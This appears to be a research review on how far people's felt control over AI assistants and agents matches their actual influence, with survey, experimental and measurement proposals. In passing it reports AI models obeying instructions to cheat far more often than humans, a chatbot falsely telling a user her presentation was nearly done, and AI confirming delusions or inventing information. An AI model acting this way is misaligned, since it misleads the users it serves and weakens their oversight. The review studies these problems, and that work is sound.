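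People who cheated with the dial may have had as much actual control as people who gave the machine explicit rules. Turning the dial all the way to profit made the machine report ten sixes, just as a rule to report six every time would have. A person could know this, feel fully in control and still prefer the dial because she did not have to write down a lie. To separate this explanation from one based on felt control, experimenters could vary how explicit the instruction is while keeping felt control constant.

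How people instructed the agent mattered more than whether it was a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and the share did not clearly differ between instructions for a person and instructions for an AI model. In a similar game about taxes, people wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income and human agents to declare 85.0 percent. These results are consistent with the finding that people who give orders accept at least as much responsibility when a robot carries them out as when a person does.

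When told to cheat fully, human agents complied about 25 to 40 percent of the time and AI models about 60 to 95 percent. Delegating to a machine can therefore produce more cheating even if people give the same instructions.

### Supervising a machine

Engineers often want operators to feel in control because they expect this feeling to improve supervision. They worry about the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which people supervising an automated system have trouble noticing faults, understanding what the system is doing and taking over from it. Ueda and colleagues mention the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447 as possible examples.

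A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation improved routine performance but made people perform worse when the automation failed. There is less evidence from professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 experiments included people other than students. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people performed after taking over, and the level of automation made no difference. In their own experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators were more aware of the situation with more automation.

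Leaving people part of the task may help. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports that pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when everything was automatic. But this is evidence about having control rather than feeling in control, and the pilots may have responded faster because they had more reason to pay attention.

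The idea that a weaker sense of agency causes out-of-the-loop failures is still mostly a hypothesis. Ueda and colleagues describe weaker agency as a proposed cause, and *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* calls it a potential mediator. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, in *Human-machine sense of agency*, go further and state that operators who have a sense of agency perform better because they are aware of what their actions will lead to.

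The hypothesis has some indirect support. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* cites studies in which people paid more attention to events they controlled, and others in which the brain's response to errors was weaker when people felt less agency. An operator who feels that she controls the aircraft's course might therefore watch it more closely.

Operators can also fail for reasons unrelated to agency. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, attribute the out-of-the-loop problem to complacency and declining vigilance, and connect it with mind wandering. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that the "loop" in Endsley and Kiris's 1995 account of the problem was mainly one of information. An operator can feel responsible for an aircraft after losing track of what it is doing, and can also follow its actions closely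 without feeling any control over them.

Some experiments have improved both the sense of agency and performance, but they also gave people more information or did some of their work. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues had people supervise simulated aircraft and told them what the system was about to do next. These messages improved performance and made people more willing to accept the system's decisions, but knowing what a system will do next can help a person supervise it however much agency she feels. In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, explaining the system's decisions and reducing the mental effort of deciding were accompanied by a stronger sense of agency and better performance.

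Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied robots that combine a user's commands with automatic control. When the robot had more autonomy, people did better at the task but felt less agency. Good joint performance therefore does not require a strong sense of agency, but the result leaves open how people would cope if the robot failed.

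*Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation* speculates that even an illusory sense of agency could solve the out-of-the-loop problem, if operators believe the system understands their intentions and acts for them. Researchers could test this by raising felt control without giving people more information or control, perhaps with Nakashima and Kumada's flash, and then making the system fail. If the speculation is right, people who saw the flash should notice the failure sooner and take over more successfully.

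Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe similar difficulties among people who supervise AI agents, including users who approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention and experienced developers who assume that an agent will do what its plan describes. They also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to check its work. Their remedies include deliberately interrupting people to make them think, rotating supervisors and preserving their skills. These measures are meant to protect attention and knowledge, and they could work without making anyone feel more in control.

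### Felt agency and meaningful human control

Felt agency also figures in the debate over meaningful human control, the idea that people should keep enough control over autonomous systems to remain responsible for them. *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (Tiebosch, 2024) proposes that research on the sense of agency can support a theory by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Their theory has two conditions: the system must respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and someone must understand the system and their own role well enough to be morally responsible for what it does (tracing).

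A system can override a command and still satisfy the tracking condition. In one version of the theory, the system should follow a person's immediate wish unless that wish conflicts with a more general aim. Tiebosch finds support for this in Wen and colleagues' dot game, where students felt more in control at long delays even though the program discarded their wrong turns. Tiebosch thinks they felt in control because the program served their aim of reaching the square.

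A system meets the tracking condition only if it acts differently when a person's reasons change. But this program would have blocked turns away from the square whatever a student wanted. The game therefore shows that people can feel more control over a system that fails the tracking condition.

Tiebosch also has to explain why people sometimes feel less agency when a system pursues their goal. In Berberian and colleagues' autopilot experiment, the system helped participants avoid other aircraft, yet their sense of agency fell. Tiebosch attributes this to their losing the ability to make decisions. Operators of a construction machine also felt less agency with goal-directed help, and Tiebosch suggests that they may have had a different but equally valid idea of how to reach the goal. Both explanations are plausible, but Tiebosch gives them after the fact and reports no new experiment. To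 test the theory, researchers would have to measure how well a system tracks people's reasons before asking them how much agency they feel.

Felt agency is even weaker evidence for the tracing condition. Tiebosch gives the example of Mark, who has no medical training and asks an AI system to diagnose a patient. The system does what he asks, so he may well feel in control, but he cannot tell whether the diagnosis is wrong. Checking whether he meets the condition would require testing his understanding of the system and its decisions.

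## What do users of AI assistants report about their own control?

Mark's feeling of control concerns a single diagnosis, but people who use AI assistants every day often report that AI has given them more control over their work, relationships and future. Researchers can partly check these reports against test scores, computer code and conversation records.

### Daily users who feel more capable

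Between April and July 2025, Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users (*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, 2026). Participants first filmed short accounts of three notable experiences with AI. The researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. In each city, they also interviewed four participants, each with a friend or relative who might describe the participant's habits differently. Twelve people later gave another interview and commented on the team's early conclusions.

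The most common report was of greater agency. Beacock and colleagues use the word for the ability to shape the world through meaningful action, which is wider than a feeling of control over particular actions. Participants described gains in completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people and, less often, finding their way through institutions. Charmaine, in Singapore, used AI to draft emails and prepare for meetings, and credited it with her higher pay and her colleagues' respect. Angela, in New York, said it had helped her to reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. (The names are pseudonyms.)

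Charmaine may be right, since better emails can help a career. But she uses AI daily, so she has few days without it for comparison, and people who act often and get the outcome they want tend to overestimate how much they caused it.

Participants kept using chatbots even after serious failures. A chatbot promised Rhonda, a business owner, an investor presentation, told her several times that it was nearly finished, and failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt that AI had taken her from 60 percent of her potential to over 80. Beacock and colleagues conclude that perceived gains in agency often explain continued chatbot use better than reliability does. Their sample favours this conclusion because it included only daily users, which excluded anyone who had given up after such a failure.

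The researchers caution that some of the gains may be illusory, or may consist of confidence without new skills or material benefits. Short-term gains could also weaken people's abilities later. Several participants feared this, including Travis, who had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. Hardly any participants felt more able to influence government, the labour market or AI itself. Google funded the study and employed four of its nine authors, and the interviews took place before AI agents were widespread.

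Users in larger surveys also report unease. In January 2025, Imagining the Digital Future (2025) surveyed 500 American users and found that 33 percent felt they were becoming too dependent on language models and 21 percent had felt manipulated by one. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, which draws on interviews with users of its assistant Claude, describes people who felt both hope and alarm. One lawyer who saved time by having AI review contracts asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?"

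### Control over results and control over the assistant

In *AI and Agency*, Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish outcome control, which is what people feel able to achieve with AI, from process control, which is how far they feel they can direct the AI while using it. For example, a person who asks an assistant to write a job application may get the job but have had little say over the wording.

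Their two studies used a nationally representative sample of American users of generative AI. In the first, people said they valued and benefited from AI mainly for completing tasks, finding information and learning. They reported social and emotional benefits less often. This suggests that Angela, who called her chatbot her "big sister", is not typical. Beacock and colleagues deliberately recruited heavy users, so the two results are compatible. But the results are not fully independent, because Rachel Xu and Beth Goldberg worked on both projects.

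In the second study, people who felt more able to shape the AI's output also felt more control over their experience with it and reported greater gains in what they could do. Iyer and colleagues argue that designers should therefore prioritize both kinds of control. But the effect may run the other way, since people who get good results may conclude that they are directing the AI well. Skilled users might also both feel more control and gain more from the AI.

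As AI systems do more of the work, users can lose control over the process but keep control over what they ask for and accept. *The declining potential for agency with LLMs* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes a user of Anthropic's Mythos model who describes what he wants and judges the result but has no say in the hundreds of small choices between: "I no longer steer; I commission." This is one person's account, but it is a careful one, because he doesn't claim to have lost control over what he asks for or accepts.

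### Whose text is it?

Researchers studying AI-assisted writing often ask about ownership as well as control. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) defines psychological ownership as the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. This differs from claiming authorship, because a person can put her name to a text that does not feel like hers.

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants. Participants did not consider themselves owners or authors of text that an AI had generated for them, yet they refrained from publicly naming the AI as its author. Personalising the text did not change this effect. Participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. They were also more willing to attribute ownership to a ghostwriter they believed to be human than to an AI.

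A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone felt they wrote the text. People may leave the AI unnamed because they are embarrassed, or because they think of it as a tool, like a spellchecker. Their sense of ownership seems to match their actual contribution more closely than a signature does. According to *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), earlier studies found that people feel less ownership the less they write, and that suggesting whole paragraphs can improve a text while making it feel less like the writer's own. The paper also describes an experiment in which a system that tracked the source of each piece of text increased writers' sense of agency and ownership.

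However, how much a person types is only a rough measure of their influence. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites a finding that people who wrote longer prompts felt more personally invested in the result, even though the AI wrote the text. It also cites evidence that people give an AI co-writer less credit than a human one. People who discount the AI's share may overestimate their own. But credit can also mean praise, which a writer may reasonably think software doesn't deserve.

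In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people who had written with an AI assistant said they felt in control because its suggestions were relevant to what they had typed, they could write their own text, and nothing had nudged them. These reasons are sensible, but the last is the weakest because most people who wrote with slanted assistants didn't notice the slant.

It is less clear how people feel about text or software they produce by repeatedly asking for revisions. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) notes that many current systems both personalise their output and let users refine it repeatedly, so researchers cannot easily tell which affects agency and ownership. The 2023 result suggests that refinement matters more, if users' requests actually change the text.

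### Better scores, inflated estimates

People can also misjudge how well they do with AI. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. In the second of two studies, 245 people had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem and 207 worked without AI. The researchers promised participants a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores.

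| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average estimate of own score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |

In the second study, ChatGPT helped people considerably, and they overestimated their scores by nearly 4 points, but so did people without AI. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes AI as distorting people's ability to judge their performance, which this result does not show, at least in points. In the first study, a statistical model estimated a larger bias with AI, but the people without AI came from an older experiment by other researchers.

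Counting errors gives a different result. People with ChatGPT got 6.69 problems wrong on average but thought they had got 2.87 wrong, which is 43 percent of the actual number. People without AI got 10.29 wrong and thought they had got 6.38 wrong, or 62 percent. People with ChatGPT made fewer errors but underestimated them by a larger proportion.

The first study, with 246 ChatGPT users, also asked participants how many problems they would have solved without AI. On average, they estimated 11.61 without it and 16.50 with it, a gain of 4.89. The actual difference from the older group was 3.53 points. Participants did not claim much credit for themselves, guessing on average that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.74, more than they thought they had solved with its help. That average is unreliable, because the answers vary so widely that some must have exceeded 20. But participants were right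 that ChatGPT would score higher alone, as it averaged 13.65, compared with 12.98 for people using it.

People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (correlation 0.21). People were also almost as confident in their wrong answers, averaging 77 out of 100, as in their right ones, averaging 82.

AI does not always make people overrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their results on a six-question final test after working with or without AI. All five groups underestimated their scores, by an average of 0.53 to 0.93 points, and the differences between groups were not significant. Studies that found overestimation used tests that differ from this one in too many ways to explain the contrast.

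The researchers did not ask participants about control in any of these experiments. The results are indirectly relevant, because people who succeed tend to rate their control higher. If this also holds for imagined success, someone who believes that she and ChatGPT solved 17 problems may feel more in control than someone who knows they solved 13.

### Coding and office agents

Programmers who use coding agents seem more aware of what they are giving up. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had people complete a programming task, answer questions about the resulting code and then extend it without an agent. Agents helped with the first task, but the people who used them understood the code less well and were no better prepared to extend it. These users also said they understood less, but they still preferred agents for their speed and ease of use.

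Their reports were therefore correct, at least about the direction of the effect. That loss matters for control because a developer who cannot change her program without the agent depends on it for every later change. Comprehension was lowest among people who pasted in prompts or accepted edits automatically. Those habits may have caused the poor understanding, or people who were already confused may have resorted to them.

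In a survey of developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), those who found it more demanding to monitor agents agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. Developers also described what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. About two-thirds of their answers mentioned reliability, and 59 percent mentioned limits on what agents could do, a clear view of their actions or a way to undo them. An undo function preserves a good deal of actual control because a developer can reverse changes she had no part in making, although she first has to notice that something is wrong.

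Development records suggest that many developers don't check agent-written code closely. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) analysed 6,819 agent-written changes accepted by software projects. Core developers reviewed these changes more thoroughly than peripheral developers, who tended to accept them even when verification was incomplete. The data include only accepted changes, so they don't show how often either group rejected one.

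There is less evidence about agents for office work. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people tried two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, on simple tasks. They generally succeeded, but struggled because the agents' abilities did not match their expectations, they had to trust the agents without evidence of credibility, and the agents did not adapt to different ways of working together. Users can therefore complete a task and still have trouble directing the agent. Both agents are now old, and newer ones may have solved some of these problems.

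### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that users had lost control, rather than asking users about it. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

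Disempowerment in this sense differs from both felt and actual control. A woman could control exactly what she writes to her sister and still be disempowered if the chatbot had misled her about what her sister had done. Deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself, since a patient who follows her doctor's advice may be acting on her own values.

Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model screened out conversations where disempowerment was barely relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For moderate and severe cases, the stronger model also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as expressions of regret or actions based on a false belief.

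| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe potential | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076 percent | 0.048 percent |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01 and 0.1 percent | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01 and 0.1 percent | 0.018 percent |

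Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

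Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and disowned the message. The summaries of these conversations include phrases such as "it wasn't me", though these are illustrations, not exact quotations. Most users who had taken on a false belief expressed no regret and went on believing it.

To find out whether users liked these conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of over 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where users' judgements or actions had apparently gone against their values, partly because the researchers often identified such cases by the users'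 regret.

A thumbs up also doesn't show that a user felt in control. She may approve because the reply was kind or matched her own view. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that encouraged them to rely on their own judgement. The ratings do show that users' approval would be a poor way to detect this kind of harm.

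The estimates are rough. Human raters and the model agreed to within one level of severity in over 95 percent of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that called everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The study's model also made some odd mistakes, such as flagging users who made Claude call them "Master" as if the users were submitting to Claude. The screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues think they undercounted actual harm, because they saw each conversation in isolation and a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so.

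Transcripts of technical work are incomplete in the same way. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) notes that a developer's request to an agent cannot show whether she later checked the result.

Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was higher when users were more vulnerable, for example because they were isolated or in crisis. Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives reported the largest gains in agency. The two studies involved different people, so they do not show that those who feel most empowered are most at risk. But Angela, who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family, fits both descriptions. Her conversations about leaving her partner might well have been classed as having disempowerment potential, although the decision may have been exactly what she wanted. To tell whether the chatbot had disempowered her, researchers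 would need evidence of what she valued beforehand and what she would have done without it, as well as what she typed and how she felt about it.

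## Can self-reported control show how much influence people keep when they delegate to AI?

It is hard to find out what one user would have done without a chatbot, but a company or regulator may only need to know whether users in general keep their influence as they delegate more. The cheapest way is to ask them every year how much control they had. This survey would be a valid indicator only if people's answers rose and fell with their actual control and the relation between the two stayed the same over time. A constant error in people's answers would still let the survey show a trend, just as a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high still shows whether a room is getting warmer, but a changing error could hide it.

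### Working back from reports to influence

Suppose that each time a user delegates a task, she either has real control over a particular outcome or does not, and afterwards she says whether she had it. Let t be the share of cases with real control, h the rate at which people report control when it is real, and f the rate at which they report it when it is not. The share of cases in which people report control is then

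r = h·t + f·(1 − t).

In this illustration, h is 0.9 throughout.

| | Real control (t) | False reports (f) | Reported control (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 percent | 0.60 | 84 percent |
| After, same rate of false reports | 40 percent | 0.60 | 72 percent |
| After, higher rate of false reports | 40 percent | 0.75 | 81 percent |

When real control halves, reports of control fall only from 84 to 72 percent, because people still claim control in most cases where they lack it. If better outcomes also lead people to claim control in 75 percent of those cases, reports fall only to 81 percent. If that share rose to 80 percent, reports would not fall at all.

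Anyone who knows h and f can solve the equation for t:

t = (r − f) / (h − f).

With 72 percent reporting control, t = (0.72 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.4, which is correct. If f rises to 0.75, 81 percent report control. A researcher who did not know that f had risen would calculate t = (0.81 − 0.60) / 0.30 = 0.7 and conclude that users had kept most of their control.

Epidemiologists use the same equation to correct for medical tests that sometimes give wrong results, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The correction fails when h equals f, because people then report control equally often whether they have it or not. If only 55 percent of people in the example reported control, t would be −0.17, an impossible value and so a sign that the assumed rates are wrong. This check would not catch the mistaken estimate of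 0.7, because 0.7 is a possible value.

The correction also needs a precise value for f. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3 percent of 225 pregnant people tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure was 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the false positive rate, which was estimated from tests of only 32 people without HIV.

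In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (Yon, Bunce and Press, 2020), 48 people rotated a hand they could not see while watching a dot on a screen. On half of the 300 trials the dot followed the hand, and on the rest it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. People said they controlled the dot on 88 percent of trials when it followed their hand (h) and on 36 percent when it did not (f).

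These rates would be a poor guide to how people use AI agents. The participants knew they would have no control half the time, but users of an agent get no such warning. The experimenters also asked for judgements only when the dot had stayed on its track, so success and failure could not affect the answers, whereas users of an agent see both good and bad results.

### Why false reports may become more common

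As in the button experiments, people claim more control over an outcome they don't affect when it often turns out well. A capable agent usually produces good results, even when it ignores part of an instruction. If it books quiet hotels for everyone, a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel gets one and has no reason to doubt that her request made a difference. As agents improve, people could therefore report more control over outcomes they don't affect.

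Yon and colleagues found that people were most likely to falsely claim control when the replayed dot moved like their hand. They conclude that illusions of control can come from noticing real correlations, without an inflated belief in one's own powers. An AI agent that has learned a user's tastes will produce such correlations all the time, because its choices will match her wishes even if her latest instruction has no effect. If she then reports control, her report might be partly true, since the agent may have learned those tastes from her earlier choices, but she would be wrong to think her latest instruction mattered.

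Users rarely see what would have happened without their instructions, and an agent can narrow the options before they choose. Suppose an agent finds 200 hotels and shows a user three. She is right to report control over which of the three she stays in, but she may have had no influence over which three she saw. If researchers ask whether she controlled "the choice of hotel", she will probably say yes, and it is unclear whether to count that answer as true.

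Reported control could also fall when actual control has not. People may feel less involved when a system carries out more of the steps, as the autopilot experiment suggests, even if they still decide the outcome that matters. If h fell from 0.9 to 0.7 while t stayed at 0.8 and f at 0.6, the share of people reporting control would fall from 84 to 68 percent. A researcher using the old value of h would then estimate t at 0.27 instead of 0.8.

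### When people change what they mean by control

Someone who knows exactly what she influenced still has to decide whether to call it "some" control or "a lot". A person used to arranging every detail of a trip may feel that approving an AI agent's plan gives her little control, but after five years of using agents, she may feel that the same approval gives her a lot.

In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) found that people in China and Mexico rated their political influence by different standards. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

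The respondents also used the same scale to rate five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. The five ranged from Alison, whose preferred candidate was about to win an election and fix the problem, to Moses, who could not vote and "suffers in silence". Everyone read about the same five people, so differences in their ratings showed differences in standards. King and colleagues then recorded where respondents had placed themselves relative to the five, rather than the words they had chosen. This reversed the order of the two countries, and 40 percent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say lower than Moses's.

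A survey about AI could use such anchoring vignettes too. Respondents might rate how much control Maria has when she approves an agent's itinerary without seeing any alternatives. If people rate Maria's control higher every year, their standard for control has dropped, and researchers can correct for it. The method assumes that people apply the same standard to Maria as to themselves and that they all picture her situation in the same way. The second assumption may be hard to meet, because people who use better agents may imagine that Maria has one too.

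Vignettes also cannot correct a mistaken belief about what happened. Someone who wrongly thinks her request determined the hotel will sincerely rate her own control above Maria's.

### The case for asking people

People's reports reflect their actual control to some extent. In Yon and colleagues' task, people claimed control more than twice as often when they had it than when they did not. In the ghost game, players mostly took credit for the direction when they had chosen it and not when the computer had. People can also underestimate their control. Gino and colleagues reported this for people who had a great deal of control, but doubts about that paper's data make this weaker evidence.

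People's sense of control also matters, whether or not it is accurate. Someone who has influence but does not believe it may stop using it, for example by no longer correcting an agent that would have followed her corrections. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* notes that people who feel in control of their lives tend to be healthier, but warns against accepting this without question because people with different values interpret their experiences differently. Good health could also make people feel more in control.

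Users know some things that no record of an agent's actions contains, such as what they originally wanted and whether they are content with the agent's choice. A log may show that a woman accepted the first hotel on the list, but not whether she liked it or was too tired to look further.

More specific questions about control could make people's answers more informative. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work situations in which an AI agent might act for them. People distinguished between how much of a task the AI should carry out, how closely they wanted to work with it, how much it should lead, and where a human should keep authority. Many were happy for it to do most of the work if they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Asked how much control she had, someone like this could truthfully say "a lot" or "very little",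 depending on which of these she had in mind. It would be more useful to ask her whether a particular outcome would have been different if she had requested something else. This comes closest to the definition of actual control, but few users can answer it from experience.

### Changing the instruction and watching the result

Researchers can answer this question for them by running copies of the agent. They can give a human assistant a task only once under the same circumstances, but they can start a software agent from the same point many times while preventing the copies from making real bookings.

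| Test | What researchers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed instruction | Give a copy of the agent the opposite request | Whether the content of the request matters |
| Withheld instruction | Leave the request out | Whether the user would have got the same result without asking |
| Override | Tell the agent to stop or change course partway through | Whether corrections take effect |
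| Seeded error | Plant a mistake in the work before the user reviews it | Whether she notices what needs correcting |

Agents can behave differently each time they run, so measuring a person's influence takes more than one comparison. Suppose a traveller asks for a quiet hotel, and 18 of 20 copies of the agent given her request book one. If 16 of 20 copies given the opposite request also book a quiet hotel, her request raised the probability of getting one by only 18/20 − 16/20 = 0.10. If only 2 of those 20 do, her request raised the probability by 0.80. She would see a quiet hotel in her itinerary about equally often in both cases.

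Seeded errors test whether a user supervising an AI agent notices its mistakes, while override tests check whether her corrections take effect. If she notices 30 percent of the agent's serious mistakes and 95 percent of her corrections take effect, she can prevent about 28.5 percent of all the serious mistakes (0.30 × 0.95). An override test alone would suggest that she had nearly complete control.

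All of these tests have limits. Researchers can reverse only the instructions they think of, and a simulated booking site may not respond like a real one. Planted mistakes may be easier to find than real ones, and people who know about the test may check more carefully than usual. If the user misses a planted mistake, researchers would also have to remove it before it does harm.

### Measuring influence in bits

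Another approach is to count how many different results a person could bring about, whether or not she ever does so. Empowerment, a measure that researchers introduced in 2005, expresses this in bits. In its simplest form it is

empowerment = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) · p(s′|a) · log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)],

where the sum runs over all actions a and later states s′. Here p(a) is how often the person takes each action, p(s′|a) is the probability of a later state given that action, and p(s′) is its overall probability. If every action reliably leads to its own result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results, so eight possible results give 3 bits. As *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes, it is zero when every action leads to the same next state.

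The empowerment formula uses the mix of actions that gives the highest value, because an average over all actions can hide a choice that matters. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers someone with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. If she picks actions at random, they carry only about 0.08 bits of information about the result. But she can choose either of two results whenever she likes, so her empowerment is 1 bit.

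*Empowerment* (2013) defines the later state as what the agent can perceive through its own sensors, so the measure depends on both influence and observation. By that definition, a user's ability to change parts of an AI agent's work that she never sees would not add to her empowerment.

Empowerment also has a serious weakness as a measure of control, because it doesn't depend on what people want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* with an example of a person who has three steps to reach her goal, which is one of four. A machine can assist her either by giving her a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals, or by freezing the switches and letting her move towards her goal.

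With the board, she can flip any one switch or do nothing at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. With the other form of help, only 13 sequences are possible, or about 3.7 bits, but she can reach every goal. A machine that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the board, even though its switches are useless. An app with dozens of settings that do not affect what its users care about would score well for the same reason.

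Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. Irrelevant switches don't affect this measure, but it can be high even when people don't get what they want. Suppose a person wants one of two things and gets the one she wants 90 percent of the time. If someone swaps the connections, so that pursuing one goal delivers the other, she never gets what she wants. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer her goal just as well as before.

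They propose a statistic that companies could calculate from records of use. Let P be the share of interactions in which the user achieves her goal, K the average number of possible goals that a result satisfies, and N the number of possible goals. The users' goals must then affect what happens by at least

P · log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) · log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)] bits.

Suppose there are four possible goals, and 90 percent of users achieve theirs. If each result satisfies one goal on average, K/N is 0.25 and the minimum is about 1.37 bits, out of a possible 2. If each result satisfies 3.6 of the four goals on average, K/N is 0.9 and the minimum is zero. Users are equally successful in both cases, but in the second they might have been just as successful if the system had ignored them. The statistic helps distinguish these cases, which a survey does poorly because a satisfied user may not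 know which one she is in.

If the minimum is zero, users may still have influence that these figures do not show. The calculation also needs a list of possible goals and a record of which one each user had. If an AI system persuaded a user to choose Lisbon before she asked for it, the log would record that she wanted Lisbon and got it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the statistic for monitoring and warn against training systems to maximise it.

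### Grading the assistant instead of the user

*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistants behave in ways that should support people's agency, defined as the capacity to shape one's future through action. A language model wrote 500 imaginary user messages for each of six kinds of behaviour. Another model graded the replies of 20 assistants, starting from ten and deducting points for each fault.

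| Behaviour | What the message contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | A request that lacks crucial information | 12.8 percent |
| Encouraging learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 30.5 percent |
| Correcting misinformation | A passage with one false statement | 30.7 percent |
| Maintaining social boundaries | A proposal for a personal or professional relationship | 37.2 percent |
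| Deferring important decisions | A request to make a major life decision | 38.7 percent |
| Avoiding value manipulation | An unusual value that conflicts with, say, money | 41.6 percent |

The assistants date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score differently. The grades are reasonably consistent with human opinion. When 468 people assessed some of the same replies, the grading model's scores agreed with their average at 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, while individual people's scores agreed with the average of the others at 0.32.

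It is debatable whether all six behaviours support agency. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that an experienced user may prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question, and that someone could see an AI that agrees to a relationship with a user as respecting the user's choice. An AI that refuses to make a decision a person wants to hand over also limits what that person can do.

The benchmark measures the assistant's behaviour, which may not reflect how much influence the user has. An assistant that asked a user which kind of hotel she wanted and then ignored her answer would still score well for asking. But the scores could help explain a change in survey results. If assistants stop asking about missing details, they must fill in more of them themselves, and users may not notice.

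### Calibrating a survey against behaviour

Researchers could combine these methods to find out how people's answers about control relate to their actual influence. Several hundred people would use an AI agent for their ordinary tasks for a few months. For a random sample of tasks, researchers would run copies of the agent with the user's request reversed or withheld, and record whether a particular outcome changed. They would then ask the user whether a different request would have changed that outcome. Comparing the users' answers with the test results would give h and f without deceiving users or interfering with their tasks.

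To test whether good results raise f, the researchers would also need to vary quality separately from control. With participants' consent, they could sometimes have the agent pick a slightly worse option in low-stakes tasks, both when the request mattered and when it did not. They would repeat the study whenever agents changed substantially, because *From case counts to probability sampling* notes that the epidemiologists' correction is unbiased only if the error rates stay constant.

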